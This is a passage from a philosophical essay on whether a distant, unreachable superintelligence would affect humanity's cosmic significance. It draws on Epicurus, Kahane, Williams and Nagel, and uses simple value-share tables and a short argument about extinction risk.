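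His confidence that a host exists also comes partly from the possibility that we live in a simulation. That possibility may be a good reason to believe in some kind of host, but it isn't evidence for a distant superintelligence that reasons about us and rewards us for obeying its norms.

### Imagined threats

If unseen minds can give us reasons to act, people could exploit this by inventing minds that make threats. For example, someone might claim that an AI in another galaxy will torture people there unless we do what it wants.

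ECL doesn't depend on threats, and Treutlein thinks coercion should not be relevant to it because nobody makes an explicit threat. But Treutlein concedes that threats might matter for the same reason bargaining does. In Treutlein's model, if agents bargain from the threats they could make, some can end up worse off than if everyone had pursued their own goals. A reader of *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a LessWrong list of replies to objections, thought ECL alone gives agents little reason to race to commit before others do. That seems right when cooperation relies only on similarity between agents, but it is less reassuring when other minds model us and respond to what they predict.

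For every AI we can imagine that would punish us for building superintelligence, we can imagine another that would punish us for not building it. Unless we have evidence that one is more likely than the other, these imagined threats give us no reason to build it or to refrain.

Even if such an AI existed, it would gain from a threat only if it expected us to give in, so a firm policy of ignoring threats would remove its reason to make them. The correlations behind ECL strengthen the case for this policy, because if we gave in, we should expect similar agents elsewhere to give in too, which would make threats more worthwhile throughout the universe.

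## Would its existence make humanity less important?

Some ancient philosophers believed in superior beings that took no part in human affairs. The Greek philosopher Epicurus, in his *Letter to Menoeceus*, described the gods as immortal and perfectly happy, and thought most people held false beliefs about them. Epicurus reasoned, in a maxim that the biographer Diogenes Laertius preserved in *Vitae philosophorum*, that such a being has no troubles and causes none for anyone else, and therefore feels neither anger nor favouritism, which he considered signs of weakness.

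His Roman follower Lucretius, in *On the Nature of Things*, placed the gods far away from our world. He wrote that they need nothing from us, so good service doesn't win them over and they feel no wrath. He also gave a physical reason why they leave us alone: they can't touch us because we can't touch them.

### An ideal that asks for nothing

The Epicureans concluded that fearing the gods or asking them for favours is pointless. O'Keefe, in *Epicurus*, mentions the legend of Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter to get good winds for the voyage to Troy. Lucretius warned that although no god will punish people for believing in angry gods, the belief itself makes them suffer.

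But the Epicureans still thought the gods deserved attention. According to O'Keefe, they worshipped the gods and tried to imitate their calm, and believed that someone who succeeded would live like a god among humans. Lucretius thought images from the gods' bodies reached human minds and that a calm person could receive them. If so, the gods were like a distant civilisation that we can see but that affects us in no other way.

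Scholars disagree about whether Epicurus meant his account of the gods literally. *Epicurus on the gods* (Konstan, 2011) argues that he thought they were real beings made of atoms, while others think he meant them as idealised pictures of human perfection. *Epicureanism* (Sedley, 1998) says that on either reading the gods mattered to Epicurus for ethical reasons, not because they explained anything about the universe. This suggests that a real superintelligence would add little as an ideal, because we can imitate an imaginary one just as well. It might also be a bad ideal. The Epicurean gods are happy by definition, but a superintelligence is by definition only very capable, and it could be miserable or cruel.

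In Cicero's *The Nature of the Gods*, a priest called Cotta attacks the Epicurean view of the gods. He asks how we could owe anything to beings who give us nothing, and what is so excellent about a god who only contemplates its own happiness. He also repeats the philosopher Posidonius's charge that Epicurus didn't believe in gods and kept them in his system to avoid unpopularity.

Cotta is right that we would owe such gods no thanks, but they could still exist, and we could still admire them. He himself praises the Stoics for saying that wise people are friends even if they don't know each other. His real complaint seems to be that the gods are not kind to anyone. That complaint would not apply to a distant AI that looked after the minds in its own galaxy, and we could admire it without owing it anything.

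### Value and significance

We might admire a superior being and still feel that it makes us less important. In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) tries to work out when this feeling is correct. He starts by separating value from significance. A pain is bad because of what it feels like, so it is equally bad in a tiny universe and an infinite one. Its significance is how much attention it deserves, which depends on what else of value is in view. A stain on your suit may be worth worrying about on an ordinary day, but not right after you witness a terrible accident.

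Cosmic significance is the attention something deserves when we impartially consider everything that exists. Kahane thinks that people who assume humanity has almost none because the universe is so large are confusing a view of everything with a view from far away. The Earth is invisible from a great distance, but someone who took everything into account would know all about the people on it. A person in agony is just as significant in a vast empty hall as in a closet, though their significance would change if the hall were full of other people in agony.

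As far as we know, most of the universe is like the empty hall. It contains a lot of gas and rock, but if a lifeless planet explodes, that doesn't matter in itself. If there is no life elsewhere, humans and other animals may be the only things in the universe that matter, which would give us "*immense* cosmic significance". If there are very many other civilisations, we are much less significant. Kahane concludes that we can't yet tell which is true, because we don't know whether we are alone.

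A single being could also make us insignificant. Kahane points out that if a perfect God existed, our value would be negligible in comparison, so people who think we need God in order to be important have it backwards. A superintelligence could have the same effect without being perfect, if its life contained far more value than all of ours.

Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, turns Kahane's idea into a formula:

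significance = value of the thing / value of everything in the universe

In Danaher's example, a universe contains nothing of moral concern except one child being tortured. That event has a significance of 1. If the universe contains ten thousand such children, each child's torture has a significance of 1/10,000.

The formula needs a small change before we can use it for an AI. If human lives were worth 100 units and a miserable AI's life were worth −100, the total would be zero and we couldn't divide by it. Misery deserves as much attention as happiness, so we should add up the amounts of good and bad without letting them cancel out.

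The formula also doesn't measure how strong our reasons to help are. If you can rescue only one of the ten thousand children, you have as much reason to do so as if there were no others. The others would compete for your help only if you could reach them, and nobody can reach an AI beyond the cosmological horizon.

### Humanity's share

Suppose the good and bad in all human lives add up to 100 units. To keep things simple, the table leaves out other animals.

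| What exists beyond Earth | Good and bad in its life, in units | Humanity's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | 0 | 100% |
| A superintelligence that feels nothing | 0 | 100% |
| A very happy superintelligence | 9,900 | 1% |
| A very miserable superintelligence | 9,900 | 1% |
| A million very happy superintelligences | 9.9 billion | 0.000001% |

Human lives contain 100 units in every row. A toothache hurts as much and a friendship is worth as much whether or not the superintelligences exist. In an infinite universe with infinitely many superintelligences, our share would be zero, as would the share of anything else finite. The formula is not much use in that case, because it would give a headache and the extinction of humanity the same significance.

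The second row assumes that only beings with feelings have value. Kahane mentions other views, such as Kant's, on which rational agency has immense value in itself. On such a view, if an AI could be a rational agent without feeling anything, its existence would still reduce our share of value.

Kahane argues against counting too many things as valuable. If the Grand Canyon had value even with nobody to enjoy it, so would trillions of canyons on other planets, and together they might outweigh all of humanity. He thinks it would be absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because of all those canyons. It seems equally absurd to feel insignificant because of a galaxy full of calculations that nobody experiences. Someone who values reason for its own sake could reply that canyons don't reason, so the argument works only for people who already think that feeling is necessary for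 value.

If the superintelligence is conscious, our importance is much harder to defend. Kahane notes that most people who think only sentience matters still put humans above other animals, because intelligence and self-awareness give us a greater capacity for well-being. By the same reasoning, a conscious superintelligence could have a greater capacity than we do.

Kahane also thinks that being rare would make us more valuable, as an ancient statue is worth more if no others like it survive. Discovering another intelligence would then reduce our value as well as our share of the universe's total value. Rarity may make us more interesting as a species, but a pain is no worse if nobody else in the universe feels pain.

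After reading a later essay by Kahane, someone who had co-written *Eternity in six hours* doubted that aliens beyond the horizon could affect our importance, since they can never affect us in any other way. This reader suggested that we might count only aliens we could in principle reach or detect. But then an AI just inside that boundary would make us less important, while an identical one just outside it would not. If importance depends on everything that exists, as Kahane says, an AI we can never detect counts too.

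### Less important to whom?

The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, rejects the idea of cosmic importance. He thinks people who feel insignificant are muddled, because they believe we have failed a test that doesn't exist. Human activities can be important from our own point of view, and the universe has no point of view. Williams allows that we might one day meet other creatures whose view of us we could respect. An AI that never interacts with us can't offer us such a view, because we will never learn what, if anything, it thinks of us.

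Kahane replies that Williams confuses the source of value with its scope. Even if things matter only because humans care about them, we can still compare how much they matter in different places. Someone who thinks humans invented mathematics can still use it to calculate the age of the universe. Similarly, someone who thinks value comes from human concerns can say that an AI's agony in another galaxy is worse than a headache here.

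This reply shows that the comparison makes sense, but Williams also objects to being guided by it. He asks us to imagine taking in all the suffering in the world at once, as an ideal impartial observer would. This would be an unbearable nightmare, and he thinks anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet if they could. He regards our special concern for other humans as a legitimate loyalty that doesn't depend on believing that humans matter most to the universe. If he is right, we could accept that humanity's share of all value is tiny and go on caring about each other as before, just as parents can love their child without believing that the child is the most important one in the world.

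In *The Absurd*, Nagel (1971) objects to arguments from scale. He asks why, if our lives are absurd because we are small, they would be less absurd if we filled the universe. Kahane agrees that size is irrelevant, so this objection doesn't apply to his view. But Nagel also doubts that superior beings could settle whether our lives have meaning. If we learned that another species had bred us for food, our role in their plans wouldn't make our lives meaningful to us, and we could still ask what the point of their lives was. A superintelligence with no plans for us seems equally unable to take meaning away. It could also step back from its own projects and doubt them, as we can with ours.

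Nagel adds that many things we do need no further justification, such as taking aspirin for a headache. A distant AI could make a headache a smaller share of the universe's value, but we would still have the same reason to take aspirin, which is to relieve the pain.

### Should it trouble us?

Kahane sees nothing wrong with not wanting to be insignificant. He also thinks it is worth knowing what is important in the universe, just as it is worth knowing how the universe began, even if we can't use the knowledge. But he doesn't think being the most important species would be much to be proud of, since it might only mean being better than cosmic dust and slightly better than apes, and if we were alone, nobody else would be there to appreciate us.

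Each of us is already insignificant by Kahane's standard, because there are billions of other people. Most of us don't find this depressing, and many of us would find it worse to be the only person alive. A distant superintelligence would make humanity less important only in the way that other people already make each of us less important. Someone might reasonably feel humbled by it, but distress would be odd, because nothing in anyone's life would have become worse.

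### If humanity ended

Kahane's later essay *Anybody Out There?* gives a reason why our importance might matter in practice. If humanity destroyed itself, the suffering and death would be terrible in any case. But he thinks any further importance of our extinction depends almost entirely on whether we are alone. If intelligent life is common, our disappearance would be a sad footnote, but if we are the only ones, it might end all value in the universe.

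Whether a distant AI's existence should affect any choice depends on how we measure the loss from human extinction. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units. If nobody else exists, extinction destroys 100% of future value. If the AI's future is worth 9,900 units, human extinction destroys only 1%. But the loss is 100 units either way, so someone who wants as much value as possible should try equally hard to prevent it.

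The AI would make a difference if it also mattered whether the universe contained any intelligent life. Suppose that the existence of intelligent life is worth an extra 1,000 units of value, and that a safety measure sacrifices 5 units to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point.

| | Value lost if humanity ends | Value of the safety measure | Worth 5 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
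| We are alone | 1,100 | 11 | Yes |
| Other intelligent life will survive | 100 | 1 | No |

One reader of Kahane's essay objected that the question has no practical consequences because we can never prove we are alone. But a probability is enough to guide a decision. If q is the probability that other intelligent life will survive, the measure is worth 1 + 10(1 − q) units, which is more than 5 as long as q is below 60%. The same reader thought we already have overwhelming selfish reasons to prevent extinction. That is a good point about disasters that would kill people alive today, but it is less relevant to risks several centuries away.

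An AI could also make our extinction a smaller loss by taking our place. If it arrived after we had died out and filled this part of the universe with happy lives, less would be lost than if the region had stayed empty, even though the AI had never interacted with any human. An AI beyond the cosmological horizon can't take our place, so it could reduce the loss only by removing the extra 1,000 units.

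Counting those extra units violates separability, as the average view does. If we counted them, how much we should spend on preventing human extinction would depend on whether other intelligent life will survive in regions we can never see.
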